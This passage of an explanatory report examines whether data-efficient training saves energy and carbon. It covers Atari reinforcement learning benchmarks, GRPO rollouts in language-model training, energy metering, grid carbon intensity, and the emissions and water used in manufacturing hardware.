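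This data efficiency takes a lot of computation. *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024) named two other agents, EfficientZero and BBF, as the best performers on the benchmark at the time. EfficientZero searches possible future moves before acting, and BBF trains its network on extra prediction tasks and periodically resets it.

The amount of extra computation varies widely. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* compares the training times of three learners with world models on Breakout, using the same type of GPU. EMERALD took 17 hours, Δ-IRIS took 27 and DIAMOND took 75. All three used the same number of steps, and each beat the human score in 11 of the 26 games.

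Even EMERALD computed for about nine hours per hour of play. At about 820 steps a second, a simpler learner could go through all 50 million steps of the conventional benchmark in the same 17 hours. A small network playing many copies of a game at once could probably reach that speed, because an Atari game needs very little computation. Saving Atari steps therefore saves hardly any energy by itself. The benchmark is mainly useful for developing methods for environments where steps are expensive.

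Very large gains in data efficiency are more likely to save compute as well. The agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) beat the human benchmark in all 57 games of a larger Atari collection after 390 million frames. The earlier Agent57 had needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play. The newer agent would have to do 200 times as much computation per frame to use as much compute in total.

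Some improvements add almost no computation. Many agents occasionally take a random action to discover something new. *Counteractive RL* (Korkmaz, 2026) replaces these random actions with the action that the network currently rates worst. Early in training the ratings are nearly meaningless, so this action is about as good as a random one. But its outcome tends to differ more from the network's prediction, so the network learns more from it. The network has to calculate the ratings anyway, so the only extra work is picking the lowest.

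Korkmaz reports a 248% improvement in performance over the baseline algorithm on Atari 100k. Both algorithms ran for the same number of steps, so the higher score did not save steps or energy. A developer who needed only the baseline's score could presumably stop earlier and save both.

### Equal steps, unequal energy

In *Greener Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Gardner, Dutta and colleagues compared the energy use of seven algorithms. They trained each one on a single workstation for a million steps on each of ten Atari games, and tracked the power draw of the workstation's processors and memory. The paper was published in *Artificial Intelligence Review* in June 2026.

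| Algorithm | Average energy per game | Games in which it had the highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| ARS | 2.83 kWh | 0 |
| TRPO | 10.96 kWh | 5 |
| DQN | 11.60 kWh | 1 |
| PPO | 12.45 kWh | 2 |
| A2C | 14.16 kWh | 1 |
| QR-DQN | 15.89 kWh | 0 |
| RecurrentPPO | 23.25 kWh | 1 |

Energy use differed by a factor of eight between algorithms trained on the same number of samples. ARS, which used the least, changes its parameters at random, checks whether the score improves and moves them in the direction that worked, so it needs no backward passes. RecurrentPPO, a version of PPO whose network has a memory, used 87% more energy than ordinary PPO.

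The paper's abstract misstates two of the differences. According to the abstract, ARS used up to 24% less energy than DQN, but the table shows that it used 24% as much, or 76% less. The abstract also gives QR-DQN's CO2 emissions as nearly 68% lower than RecurrentPPO's, but they were 68% as high, or 32% lower. The two percentages compare different pairs of algorithms, so they don't show whether emissions fell by more than energy use.

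The absolute figures are doubtful as well. Gardner and colleagues give an average time of 1,586 seconds for RecurrentPPO. Using 23.25 kWh in that time would require about 53 kilowatts, far more than any workstation draws. PPO's energy use also ranged from 1.4 kWh on Breakout to 29.5 kWh on Chopper Command for the same number of steps. The table is therefore better evidence of how the algorithms rank than of how much energy they used. ARS's rank is the best supported, since it used the least energy in all ten games.

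Gardner and colleagues conclude that data efficiency matters more for energy use than the computation per step. Their experiment can't support this, because every run had the same number of steps, so differences in energy must have come from what happened during each step. To test the conclusion, they would have to train each algorithm to the same score and compare the energy each one used.

The scores differed widely. ARS scored zero in Video Pinball, where TRPO averaged almost 19,000 points. In Pong, every algorithm lost by nearly the maximum margin, so none of the energy used on that game produced a useful player. Gardner and colleagues also trained each combination only once, and reinforcement learning results often vary a good deal between runs.

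### Using less energy per step

Yang, Wan and Sun (2025), in *Energy Consumption Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much energy each part of the learning loop used. They ran three algorithms on small control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Acting and moving data in and out of storage accounted for more than 60% of the GPU's energy in every experiment.

This was mostly because the GPU sat nearly idle, still drawing power, while the simulators ran on an ordinary processor, whose energy use Yang and colleagues did not measure. The algorithms also updated their networks infrequently, one every 20 steps and another every 5. With one or more updates per step, updating would take a much larger share.

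When a GPU is mostly idle, extra arithmetic adds little to its energy use. Yang and colleagues found that making a small network 12 times as large raised energy use by only 5%, while making a larger one 3 times as large raised it by 30%. An agent with a small network may therefore be able to learn in fewer steps by using a bigger one, with almost no increase in energy use.

Developers can also make the simulator faster. OpenAI Gym, a popular collection of environments, is written in Python, which is convenient but slow. Andersen, Goodwin and Granmo (2022), in *CaiRL*, rewrote several of its control tasks in C++, a faster language. With the same learning algorithm, this cut training time by about 30% on average. On the pole-balancing task, emissions from running the simulator fell by a factor of 4.8 without graphics and about 1,500 with them.

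Andersen and colleagues give much higher ratios in their text, up to 147,578, because they mistake percentages for multiples. The difference with graphics is so large mainly because the older version had to capture images from an on-screen window.

Lower number precision saves energy on the other part of acting, choosing the actions. Some training systems use several actors, copies of the network that collect steps in parallel and send them to a central learner. *QuaRL* (Lam, Chitlangia and colleagues, 2019) introduced ActorQ, which converts the actors' numbers from 32 bits to 8, making them less exact but faster to process. The learner keeps full precision because rounding errors in its updates could stop it from improving.

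The approach works because a slightly wrong number rarely changes which action looks best. Training also tends to make these networks robust because it adds some randomness to their actions. In the tested system, the actors ran on slow processors and held up the learner, so making them faster shortened the whole run.

Lam and colleagues first reported that quantization made training 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast. Krishnan and Faust (2022), in *Quantization for Fast and Environmentally Sustainable Reinforcement Learning*, later reported 1.5 to 5.4 times. They also found that carbon emissions fell by 47% to 73%, depending on the task, while performance stayed the same. Quantization made each step faster but did not reduce the number of steps the learner needed, so these gains did not come from data efficiency.

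### When fewer steps save energy

The best choice depends on the resources a step uses compared with an update. Rybkin and colleagues estimated this from running time, converting the time for one step into an equivalent number of operations. Their figures were 10 billion for DeepMind Control, 5 billion for OpenAI Gym and only 10,000 for Isaac Gym.

In Isaac Gym, a million steps therefore cost about as much as one step in DeepMind Control. The comparison is rough, but developers using a simulator this fast have little reason to save steps for their own sake. They can collect billions of samples and make relatively few updates. Making more updates still helps if updates are so rare that adding some reduces total compute as well as the number of steps. Beyond that point, greater data efficiency probably uses more energy.

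With slower simulators, whether more updates per step save time also depends on the size of the network. The network that Rybkin and colleagues used for DeepMind Control had 4.9 million parameters. Each update required about 25 billion operations and took more than twice as long as a simulator step. By their figures, going from one update per step to four would increase the total time by 37%. In OpenAI Gym, the network had only 150,000 parameters, and each update required about 0.6 billion operations and took an eighth as long as a step. The same change would reduce the total time by 35%. Energy use won't match these times exactly, but it should change in the same direction if the machine draws similar power throughout.

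A developer with a slow simulator can also speed it up, which saves energy without changing the learning algorithm. The extra updates may then no longer be worthwhile.

Data efficiency is most likely to save energy on physical robots. Suppose a robot and its computer draw 100 watts and take 20 steps a second, or 5 joules per step. An update of the DeepMind Control network would use about 0.06 joules at the efficiency of the nanochat run, or 0.6 joules if the small network used the chip a tenth as efficiently. Based on the fit for DeepMind Control, four updates per step would cut total energy by 14% to 22%. They would also save wages and wear, which usually matter far more than the energy to whoever runs the robot. The same reasoning applies wherever acting takes a lot of energy or money, including in reinforcement learning for language models, which have to write out each attempt.

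Reusing a trained agent can save steps in all of these settings. *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies this idea to Atari 100k by pretraining the network so that it learns more from its two hours of play. Those two hours don't include the pretraining, which also adds to the electricity bill.

The break-even formula for data pruning also applies here. If the advance training uses as much energy as ten ordinary runs and halves the energy of each later run, the savings equal the energy used in advance after 20 runs. A laboratory that trains one agent for one game would therefore use more energy with advance training than without it. If an earlier project has already trained a suitable agent, starting from that agent requires no new advance training and saves energy from the first run, provided that the new task is similar enough for the agent's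 skills to carry over.

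## Reinforcement learning of language models

In reinforcement learning of language models, "sample" can mean either a training problem or an attempt the model generates at solving one. The model has to write out every attempt, so needing fewer attempts should save energy, as it does when training uses a slow simulator. However, the most striking claims of data efficiency count training problems, which take almost no energy to supply.

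### Prompts and rollouts

Developers use reinforcement learning for problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code with tests. The model writes several answers, called rollouts, to each prompt, and the program scores each one, often 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that was used to train the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, compares each score with the average for the same prompt. If two of eight rollouts are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones score 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The update makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

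People supply the prompts, which belong to step 1 of the argument. The model produces the rollouts, which take compute and belong to step 2. For one round of training,

compute ≈ prompts × rollouts per prompt × tokens per rollout × compute per token

By the rule of thumb, each token takes about 8 operations per parameter, 2 for the forward pass that generates it and 6 for training on it. A round with 128 copies of one problem takes as much compute as a round with 128 different problems, if the answers are equally long.

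Writing the rollouts takes only a quarter of these operations but usually most of the time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) found that rollouts took 49% of the time for fairly short answers and 58% for longer ones, and cites other measurements of 70% to over 90%. A model writes its tokens one after another, which leaves much of a chip's capacity unused, and chips that finish early wait for the longest answer. In a test in *ReFlow* (Tian, Su and colleagues, 2026), GPUs were idle for up to 60% of a round. The research group Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pre-training. An operation in reinforcement learning therefore probably takes more energy than one in pre-training.

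### Training on a single problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on one problem. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, almost the same as after training on 1,209 problems. Each round used 128 prompts, repeating problems when there were too few to fill the batch, and eight rollouts per prompt, for a total of 1,024 rollouts regardless of how many problems the training set contained.

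| Training set | Rounds to best average | Rollouts | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One geometry problem | 2,000 | 2.05 million | 35.7% |
| One algebra problem | 1,540 | 1.58 million | 35.0% |
| Both problems | 1,980 | 2.03 million | 36.6% |
| 1,209 problems | 1,560 | 1.60 million | 35.9% |
| 7,500 problems | 2,000 | 2.05 million | 36.7% |

Cutting the number of problems by a factor of 1,209 did not reduce the number of rollouts, which rose by 28% with the geometry problem. If a rollout averaged 1,000 tokens (the limit was 3,072), the model generated about 2 billion tokens for that one problem. Generating these tokens and training on them would take 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, more than half the compute of the nanochat run.

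Within 100 rounds, the model was solving its one training problem nearly every time, so about 95% of the rollouts came after that point. GRPO learns from differences between answers, so it provides no training signal when all eight are right. But the training also included an entropy term, which rewards the model for varying its answers. Without that term, scores hardly improved after round 150.

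Wang and colleagues chose the problems by first training the model for 500 rounds on all 1,209 and ranking them by how much its success rate on each one varied. At the same batch size, this initial training adds another 512,000 rollouts. A developer could probably skip it, because training on the lowest-ranked problem raised the score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 72.2%, compared with 74.4% for the geometry problem.

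One reason for these results is that the model could already do the mathematics. Before training, it could usually complete every step of the algebra problem except a final cube root. Whether training used one problem or 1,209, some of the gain came from learning to present answers in the expected format. Training on the entropy term alone, without checking any answers, raised the MATH500 score to 63.4% in 20 rounds. This achieved about 70% of the gain with 1% of the rollouts, so stopping early might save far more energy than using fewer problems.

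The result also depends on the model. *Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) warns against testing such methods only on Qwen2.5-Math, because even spurious rewards can improve it. On a model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, training on one problem raised the average score by 6.9 points, while training on 1,209 problems raised it by 11.7. By contrast, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that one specially designed problem improved reasoning in several sciences more than larger datasets did. Using such a problem means people don't have to write thousands of others, but the model still has to generate the rollouts.

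### Prompts that give no learning signal

Reducing rollouts is a better way to save energy, and many rollouts contribute nothing. If all the rollouts for a prompt get the same score, each one equals the average and the update ignores them. For a prompt that the model solves with probability p, and with G independent rollouts, this happens with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

The table uses eight rollouts. The last column divides eight by the share of groups that do give a signal.

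| Chance of solving the prompt | Groups with identical scores | Rollouts per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 8 |
| 75% | 10% | 9 |
| 90% | 43% | 14 |
| 95% | 66% | 24 |
| 99% | 92% | 104 |

Very hard prompts are just as wasteful as very easy ones, since a group of answers is as likely to get identical scores when the chance of success is 5% as when it is 95%. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, had a model with 1.7 billion parameters answer 37,970 mathematics problems eight times each. It got 34% of them wrong every time and 17% right every time. On a set of programming problems, the two groups together made up 68%. Each doubling of the number of rollouts per prompt removed only about a fifth of the groups with identical scores. Partial credit makes identical scores rare. When Koyluoglu trained a model to write financial research reports, which were graded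 against a list of criteria, only 1% of groups had identical scores.

One remedy, used by DAPO, a variant of GRPO, is to discard the useless groups and generate new ones until the batch is full. This keeps the updates informative, but generating the discarded answers still uses energy, an objection that *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) also raises. In Koyluoglu's experiments, DAPO generated 34,280 rollouts to train on 16,000.

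Predicting which prompts will be useful avoids that extra computation, but the prediction may need rollouts of its own. Koyluoglu sorted the problems into nine groups by how many of the eight answers were right, then favoured the groups whose scores currently varied most. With 16,000 rollouts, this reached 42.3% accuracy on new problems, about the same as DAPO and better than random selection reached with 32,000. But the initial sorting took 303,760 rollouts. Each later run uses 18,280 fewer rollouts than DAPO, so it takes 17 runs to save more rollouts than the sorting used.

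One of these runs uses only 2,000 prompts, so a developer could sort far fewer problems. Sorting 5,000 would take 40,000 rollouts, and three runs would save at least that many if the smaller pool worked as well. But selection doesn't help reach every accuracy target. Random selection reached 40.5% accuracy with 4,000 rollouts, while Koyluoglu's method took 8,000, not counting those used for sorting.

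Other methods have a lower cost of prediction:

- GRESO skips prompts whose recent rollouts all got the same score, so it needs no extra rollouts. Gholipour and colleagues report that it used up to 3.35 times fewer rollouts and halved the training time. It works only if the same prompts come up repeatedly.
- VIGOR, from *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), writes a few rollouts for each prompt and spends the rest of the budget where the scores vary. It reached its target with 2.3 times fewer rollouts. The trial rollouts come out of the same budget, so this saving is already net of the cost of prediction.
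- Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection*, test 256 questions and estimate the difficulty of the others from their similarity to these. Together with reusing old rollouts, this cut the time needed to match GRPO by 23% to 62%, or 41% on average.

Sun and colleagues' method uses 2,048 rollouts each time it tests the 256 questions, half as many as a normal round. The 41% is a net saving only if the timings include the test rollouts. Testing every few rounds instead of every round would reduce the number of test rollouts.

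Training time is a better guide to energy use than the number of rollouts. GRESO reduced training time by less than it reduced rollouts because the model still had to learn from the useful ones. MoPPS, another method in the survey by Gholipour and colleagues, cut rollouts by 75% to 79% but made training only 1.8 times as fast.

Removing most of the useless groups doesn't guarantee a better model. Koyluoglu compared ten ways of dividing up the rollouts and found no correlation between the share of useless groups removed and the gain in accuracy. The gain was larger when each round contained prompts of more varied difficulty. The best learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also differed between methods, so a comparison at a single learning rate can make either method look better. Koyluoglu tuned the rate separately for each method, so the modest gains are more believable than larger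 ones measured at a single rate.

### Reusing old rollouts

GRPO normally discards rollouts after one round. Keeping them for later rounds is like raising the updates-to-data ratio, but here the reused data is text that took a lot of computation to generate.

If half of each batch comes from old rollouts, the model generates half as many new ones. By the rule of thumb, this saves an eighth of the operations, because the model still trains on the whole batch. But if generation takes 80% of the time, halving it saves 40%. The energy saving is probably somewhere in between, since idle chips still draw power.

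Old rollouts become less useful as the model changes. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, found that a language model drifts quickly with each update and that outdated rollouts can destabilise training. They delete rollouts past a certain age and add the rest to a full set of new ones. In *ExGRPO* (2025), the model did best when old rollouts made up half the batch. When they made up three-quarters, it did worse than with no reuse.

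Tian and colleagues report that their system, ReFlow, processed up to 2.06 times as much training data in the same time, with similar or better final performance. Part of the gain came from moving GPUs between generating rollouts and training as the workload changed. Reusing a fixed share of the previous round's rollouts slowed learning. They also cite a method that increased training time by about 15% because it added old rollouts to the new ones instead of replacing some of them, and reuse saves compute only when it replaces new rollouts. *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* concludes that using only fresh rollouts is wasteful when generating them takes a lot of compute.

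*RLEP* (2025) reuses rollouts from an earlier run, mixing in correct answers collected from a model that has already gone through reinforcement learning. The second run may learn faster, but any estimate of the energy used has to include both runs.

*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) reports that repeating the original algorithm on saved rollouts usually made the model collapse, but training the starting model to imitate those rollouts, both right and wrong, recovered the performance of the full run. The rollouts from the last few rounds were often enough. Much of the compute therefore goes into finding better answers, and learning from them afterwards takes much less. Somebody with the saved answers could train a similar model with a fraction of the energy, but only after the first developer had used the energy needed to find them.

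### A thousand worked solutions

A developer can also skip reinforcement learning and fine-tune a model on worked solutions from a stronger one. In *s1* (2025), researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington narrowed 59,000 candidate examples to 1,000 and used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The run took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). That is about 7 GPU-hours, or about 9 kWh with the overheads used in the worked example, which is less than a third of the energy of the nanochat run.

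LIMO, another project from 2025, fine-tuned the same model on about 800 solutions. Its developers argued that pre-training had already given the model the knowledge it needed and that a few good examples could show it how to reason with that knowledge. *m1* (2025) applied the s1 method to medicine. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples took a few hours on 16 H100s.

Step 2 holds for the fine-tuning run itself. Training on all 59,000 examples for the same number of epochs would take about 400 GPU-hours. But the fine-tuning depends on two much larger runs, which trained the base model and the teacher. The main training stage of Olmo 3 32B, which is about the same size as s1's base model, used about 160,000 times as much energy as the fine-tuning. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) points out that the worked solutions came from the teacher,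 a Google reasoning model.

Generating the solutions probably took more energy than fine-tuning on them. The researchers favoured long chains of reasoning when they chose the 1,000 questions to keep, so the teacher model had to write solutions for far more. If it wrote 5,000 tokens for each of the 59,000 candidates, it wrote about 300 million tokens. At the energy use per token that the DocDjinn developers guessed for Claude, that would take about 60 kWh, seven times as much as the fine-tuning.

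Google built the teacher model for many users, so only a tiny share of the compute used to train it should be attributed to one fine-tuning project. But counting only the 7 GPU-hours leaves out most of the compute the result depends on.

### How large the runs are

Reinforcement learning can take a lot of compute even for a small model. Sun and colleagues cite DeepScaleR, a run that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems, took 3,800 A100 GPU-hours and cost about $4,500. An A100 draws at most about 400 watts, so the GPUs used up to 1.5 MWh, about a twentieth of the GPU energy for pre-training OLMo 1B. DeepScaleR limited rollouts to 8,000 tokens at first, then raised the limit to 16,000 and later 24,000. Gholipour and colleagues list this as an 18-fold saving in compute, which came from shorter rollouts, not fewer prompts.

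The largest companies are rapidly expanding their use of reinforcement learning, though they publish few figures. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote in January that laboratories were focused on scaling it up. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, disclosed that reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model used more compute than pre-training the underlying base model. If that becomes common, the number of rollouts will affect energy use as much as the amount of training text does.

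Long tasks make rollouts especially expensive. A score of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that the hardest tasks take over a million tokens per attempt, so the model gets less than one bit per million tokens. By that estimate, reinforcement learning yields about a millionth as much information per FLOP as pre-training, which explains why developers need so many rollouts. The difference in usefulness may be smaller, because a bit about which solution works can be far more useful than a bit about the next word on a web page.

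In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's benchmark results to compare giving a model more reinforcement learning with letting it use more compute when answering. Developers typically needed 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much compute when answering. Ord argues that such increases were possible only because the early runs were so small, and that they will soon be impractical. Epoch AI replies that the data behind this comparison are limited and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more compute-efficient since those models were trained. Better prompt selection and reuse of rollouts both save compute, but the two- or threefold savings measured so far are small compared with a 10,000-fold increase.

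## From compute to the energy and carbon of one model

A method that saves compute generally also saves electricity (step 3) and emissions (step 4), but the size of the savings depends on the hardware, the power supply and how much people use the finished model.

### Where to put the meter

An energy figure depends on where developers measure the power. Sensors inside the chips record what processors and memory draw, but miss fans, power supplies and network equipment. A meter on the server or the rack picks up more of these, and the building's main meter includes everything. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (Kim, Yoo and Chung, 2025) points out that the outer meters give a more complete total but make it hard to tell which component used the electricity. Developers without access to a meter often estimate energy use by multiplying the running time by the chips' maximum rated power.

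Luccioni and colleagues used both methods for BLOOM. They multiplied 1.08 million GPU-hours by a rated power of 400 watts, which gave the 433 MWh usually quoted for the final training run. They also measured the power draw of the French computer cluster where it ran.

| What the cluster was doing | Additional power | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Running only the network, storage and cooling | 27 kW | 13.5% |
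| Keeping unused servers switched on | 64 kW | 32% |
| Training BLOOM | 109 kW | 54.5% |

Almost half of the power was used to keep the machines ready to work. To account for this, Luccioni and colleagues added 257 MWh to the 433, for a total of 690 MWh. This total probably counts some electricity twice, because a chip's rated power already includes what it draws when idle. If the cluster drew the measured 200 kilowatts for all 118 days, it used about 568 MWh, and running it emitted 32 tonnes instead of 39.

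Less than half of the power in an AI data centre goes to the chips, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). The overhead factors in the worked example (1.74 for the rest of the equipment and 1.2 for the building) imply a similar share, 48%.

### Why energy doesn't follow operation counts

In *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints*, Henderson, Hu and colleagues (2020) tested whether FLOPs predict energy use. They ran one image through a range of trained image classifiers, 50,000 times each, and measured the electricity used. FLOPs explained 99.9% of the variation in energy use among versions of a single design, VGG, but only 8% across different designs.

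One reason is that chips also use time and energy to move numbers in and out of memory, and some model designs do very little arithmetic on each number fetched. Henderson and colleagues cite MobileNet, a network designed to need few operations, in which one type of layer performed 3% of the operations but took 83% of the training time.

For data efficiency, this is mostly good news. A developer who trains the same model on half the samples, on the same machine, should use about half the energy. But FLOPs are a poor guide when a method saves samples by changing the design of the model. (The experiment also measured trained models in use, and training may behave somewhat differently.)

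Training runs also differ in how much of a chip's peak speed they use. To convert published FLOP counts into GPU-hours, Morand and colleagues assume that chips run at 27% of their peak speed. The nanochat run reached about half of an H100's peak, so this method would give nearly twice its actual GPU time.

When Morrison and colleagues trained OLMo 2 7B, each GPU drew over 600 watts during training and just over 100 watts when training paused to save a copy of the model. Idle time is a bigger problem in reinforcement learning. For Olmo 3, they used some GPUs to generate rollouts and others to update the model. The GPUs updating the model were idle about 75% of the time and drew 130 to 220 watts, compared with about 600 watts for those generating rollouts. The last stages of training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model used 98 MWh, 17 times as much as the equivalent stages for the version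 that answers without long reasoning. Generating rollouts took 87% of that energy, so halving the number of rollouts would have saved far more than halving the number of updates, which would have saved very little.

In *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) put a physical meter on a server that was training an image classifier on ImageNet. They kept the model and images the same and changed one other thing at a time.

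| Change | Effect on images processed per joule |
|---|---|
| Lower number precision where possible, with larger batches | +195% |
| That plus compiled code and a faster attention routine | over +300% |
| Images on a mechanical hard disk instead of a solid-state drive | −65% |
| A second GPU | about the same |

Together, the software settings cut the energy per image by about three-quarters, far more than the quarter to a third that Wilson and colleagues saved by removing 25% of ImageNet. Storing the images in a format that could be read in sequence almost eliminated the hard disk's disadvantage. The two newest generations of GPU were about twice as efficient as the generation before them, which was about five times as efficient as its predecessor. These gains came partly from newer chips supporting more of the software settings.

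These figures are based on images processed, not accuracy reached. A model trained at lower precision could in principle need more epochs, which would reduce the saving. Still, a developer who hasn't updated the software can probably save more energy by doing so than by pruning the dataset, and can do both.

Henderson and colleagues made a similar comparison for reinforcement learning. They trained several algorithms on two Atari games for five million steps each and ranked them by score per kilowatt-hour. On Pong, PPO did about as well as DQN with the same number of samples but much less electricity. If each student in a class of 235 did five training runs, using PPO instead of DQN would save 888 kWh in total, or about 0.76 kWh per run.

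### The same run on two grids

Carbon intensity depends on what generates the electricity. Henderson and colleagues give life-cycle figures of 820 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour for coal and 24 for hydropower. A grid that runs almost entirely on hydropower can therefore have a carbon intensity of about 20 grams, while a grid of old plants burning poor-quality coal or oil shale might reach 1,300.

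| Training run | Energy | At 20 g | At 332 g (Texas site) | At 1,300 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 30 kWh | 0.6 kg | 10 kg | 39 kg |
| Half the text | 15 kWh | 0.3 kg | 5 kg | 20 kg |
| A tenth of the text, ten epochs, twice the model size | 61 kWh | 1.2 kg | 20 kg | 79 kg |
| Olmo 3 32B, main stage | 1,423 MWh | 28 t | 472 t | 1,850 t |

Location changes the emissions of an identical run by a factor of 65. A developer would have to cut compute by 98.5% to get the same reduction by using fewer samples. Even the least energy-efficient run in this example emits far less on the clean grid than the most energy-efficient one does on the dirty grid. But the Slowrun ensemble, which used about 880 kWh to learn from a tenth of the text, would emit 18 kilograms on the clean grid, more than the standard run it replaces would emit on the dirty one, which is at most 10 kilograms.

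Real models show the same effect. *LLaMA* (2023), the report on Meta's first Llama models, gives training emissions of 27 tonnes for BLOOM, on a grid at 57 grams per kilowatt-hour, and 82 tonnes for OPT, an earlier Meta model of about the same size, on a grid at 231 grams. Dividing emissions by grid intensity shows that BLOOM used about a third more electricity than OPT but emitted about a third as much carbon. To compare the models and not their locations, Meta's researchers recalculated both figures at the American average of 385 grams, which makes BLOOM's emissions higher than OPT's.

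Training is unusually easy to move to another location, since nobody is waiting for an immediate answer. Developers can also delay it until the electricity is cleaner. In California, where solar supplies much of the daytime electricity, Henderson and colleagues found that experiments run during the day emitted about two-thirds as much carbon as those run at night. A service that answers users is harder to move because distance adds delay. Henderson's team calculated that using the more efficient of two translation models for 100 billion words a day would save 12,768 kilograms of CO2 equivalent daily in Estonia, but only 378 in Quebec.

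### What an extra kilowatt-hour emits

All of these figures use a grid's average intensity, which is its total emissions divided by the electricity supplied. That's a reasonable way to allocate responsibility, but it doesn't show how emissions would change if the training run didn't happen. In *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) distinguish attributional life-cycle studies, which assign a product its share of existing impacts, from consequential ones, which estimate the impacts the product causes. Their own study is attributional.

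The answers can be very different. Suppose a region gets nearly all its power from dams that are already producing as much as their water allows, and sells the surplus to its neighbours. A new training run there leaves less to sell, so a neighbour burns more gas. If the gas plant emits about 490 grams per kilowatt-hour, the 30 kWh run adds about 15 kilograms to global emissions, not 0.6. Moving the run to this grid therefore cuts emissions much less than one would expect from the table, and saving electricity there cuts them much more. The opposite can happen on a coal-heavy grid on a windy night, when an extra run might use power that would otherwise go to waste.

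Over several years, added demand also affects which power plants companies build. Ostrovsky reports that AI companies without enough grid connections have started generating power on site, typically from natural gas. Ostrovsky puts the nonrenewable share of data centres' electricity at roughly 65% in 2026, up from 60% in 2020, and the American grid's share at 57%. (These shares seem to leave out nuclear power. Including it would make the grid's figure much higher.) The grid average may therefore slightly understate the emissions from new AI demand in the United States.

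Companies' purchases of clean power complicate the accounting further. Henderson and colleagues left them out because companies may count clean electricity under these contracts that a new plant has yet to supply. Some data centres buy clean power directly, but outsiders usually can't tell how clean the supply is at any given hour.

Step 4 still holds, because using less electricity rarely raises emissions. But the same data-efficient method can save 65 times as much carbon in one place as in another, so a claim about its carbon savings means little without a location.

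### Making the hardware

Embodied emissions make up a larger share of the total where the electricity is cleaner. They were 11.2 of the 50.5 tonnes that Luccioni and colleagues attributed to BLOOM's final training, or 22%. They were 4% of the total for the Olmo 3 project, which used dirtier electricity from Texas. If the worked example ran on the 20-gram grid, manufacturing would account for about a third of its emissions.

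Published carbon figures for the hardware differ widely, mostly because some include the server and others cover only the chip. Morrison and colleagues assume 463 kilograms of CO2 equivalent per H100, while *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) uses 164 kilograms, from a footprint that Nvidia published for the chip. The higher figure comes from the BLOOM study, which estimated 2,500 kilograms for a server and 150 for each of its eight GPUs, for a total of 3,700 kilograms, or 463 per GPU. The older guess of 150 kilograms for the chip alone is close to Nvidia's 164, although Nvidia's figure is incomplete.

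The emissions per GPU-hour also depend on how long the hardware lasts and how much it is used. The 13 grams per GPU-hour in the worked example come from spreading the 463 kilograms over four years of continuous use. A GPU used half the time over those four years has twice that footprint per hour of use.

Emissions from manufacturing hardware matter a good deal for small laboratories. In their study of local training, López-Rauhut and colleagues modelled one server in Germany from 2021 to 2026. When used 30% of the time, it caused 1,956 kilograms of emissions, 994 of them from manufacturing. Halving the computation would cut the total by only about 25%, because the manufacturing emissions would stay the same. At this level of use, upgrading the GPU once made no difference to the total, and upgrading it twice raised the total by 10%. With heavy use, one upgrade cut emissions by 13%. Replacing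 the whole server along with the GPU increased emissions in every German scenario.

Manufacturing chips also uses scarce metals, which life-cycle studies convert into the equivalent weight of antimony. The German server accounted for 84 grams, rising to 100 with two new GPUs and 308 with two new servers. Running a machine more efficiently can't recover these metals, so a data-efficient method saves them only if somebody buys less hardware as a result.

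Studies disagree about where most of the water is used. Developing Olmo 3 consumed an estimated 15,887 cubic metres, and Morrison and colleagues attribute all but 40 of them to the power plants that supplied the electricity, because the data centre's cooling system recirculates its water. At their rate of 1.29 litres per kilowatt-hour, the worked example uses about 39 litres. López-Rauhut and colleagues, however, found that manufacturing the local server used more than a thousand times as much water as running it.

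The two estimates measure different things. Morrison and colleagues counted about 100 litres per GPU, mainly used at the chip factory. López-Rauhut and colleagues counted the whole supply chain and gave more weight to water from dry regions. They describe their manufacturing figures as rough orders of magnitude. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* counts only on-site cooling water, which would have been zero for Olmo 3. Saving electricity saves water at most power plants, but nobody has established how this saving compares with the water used in manufacturing.

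### The runs before the final run

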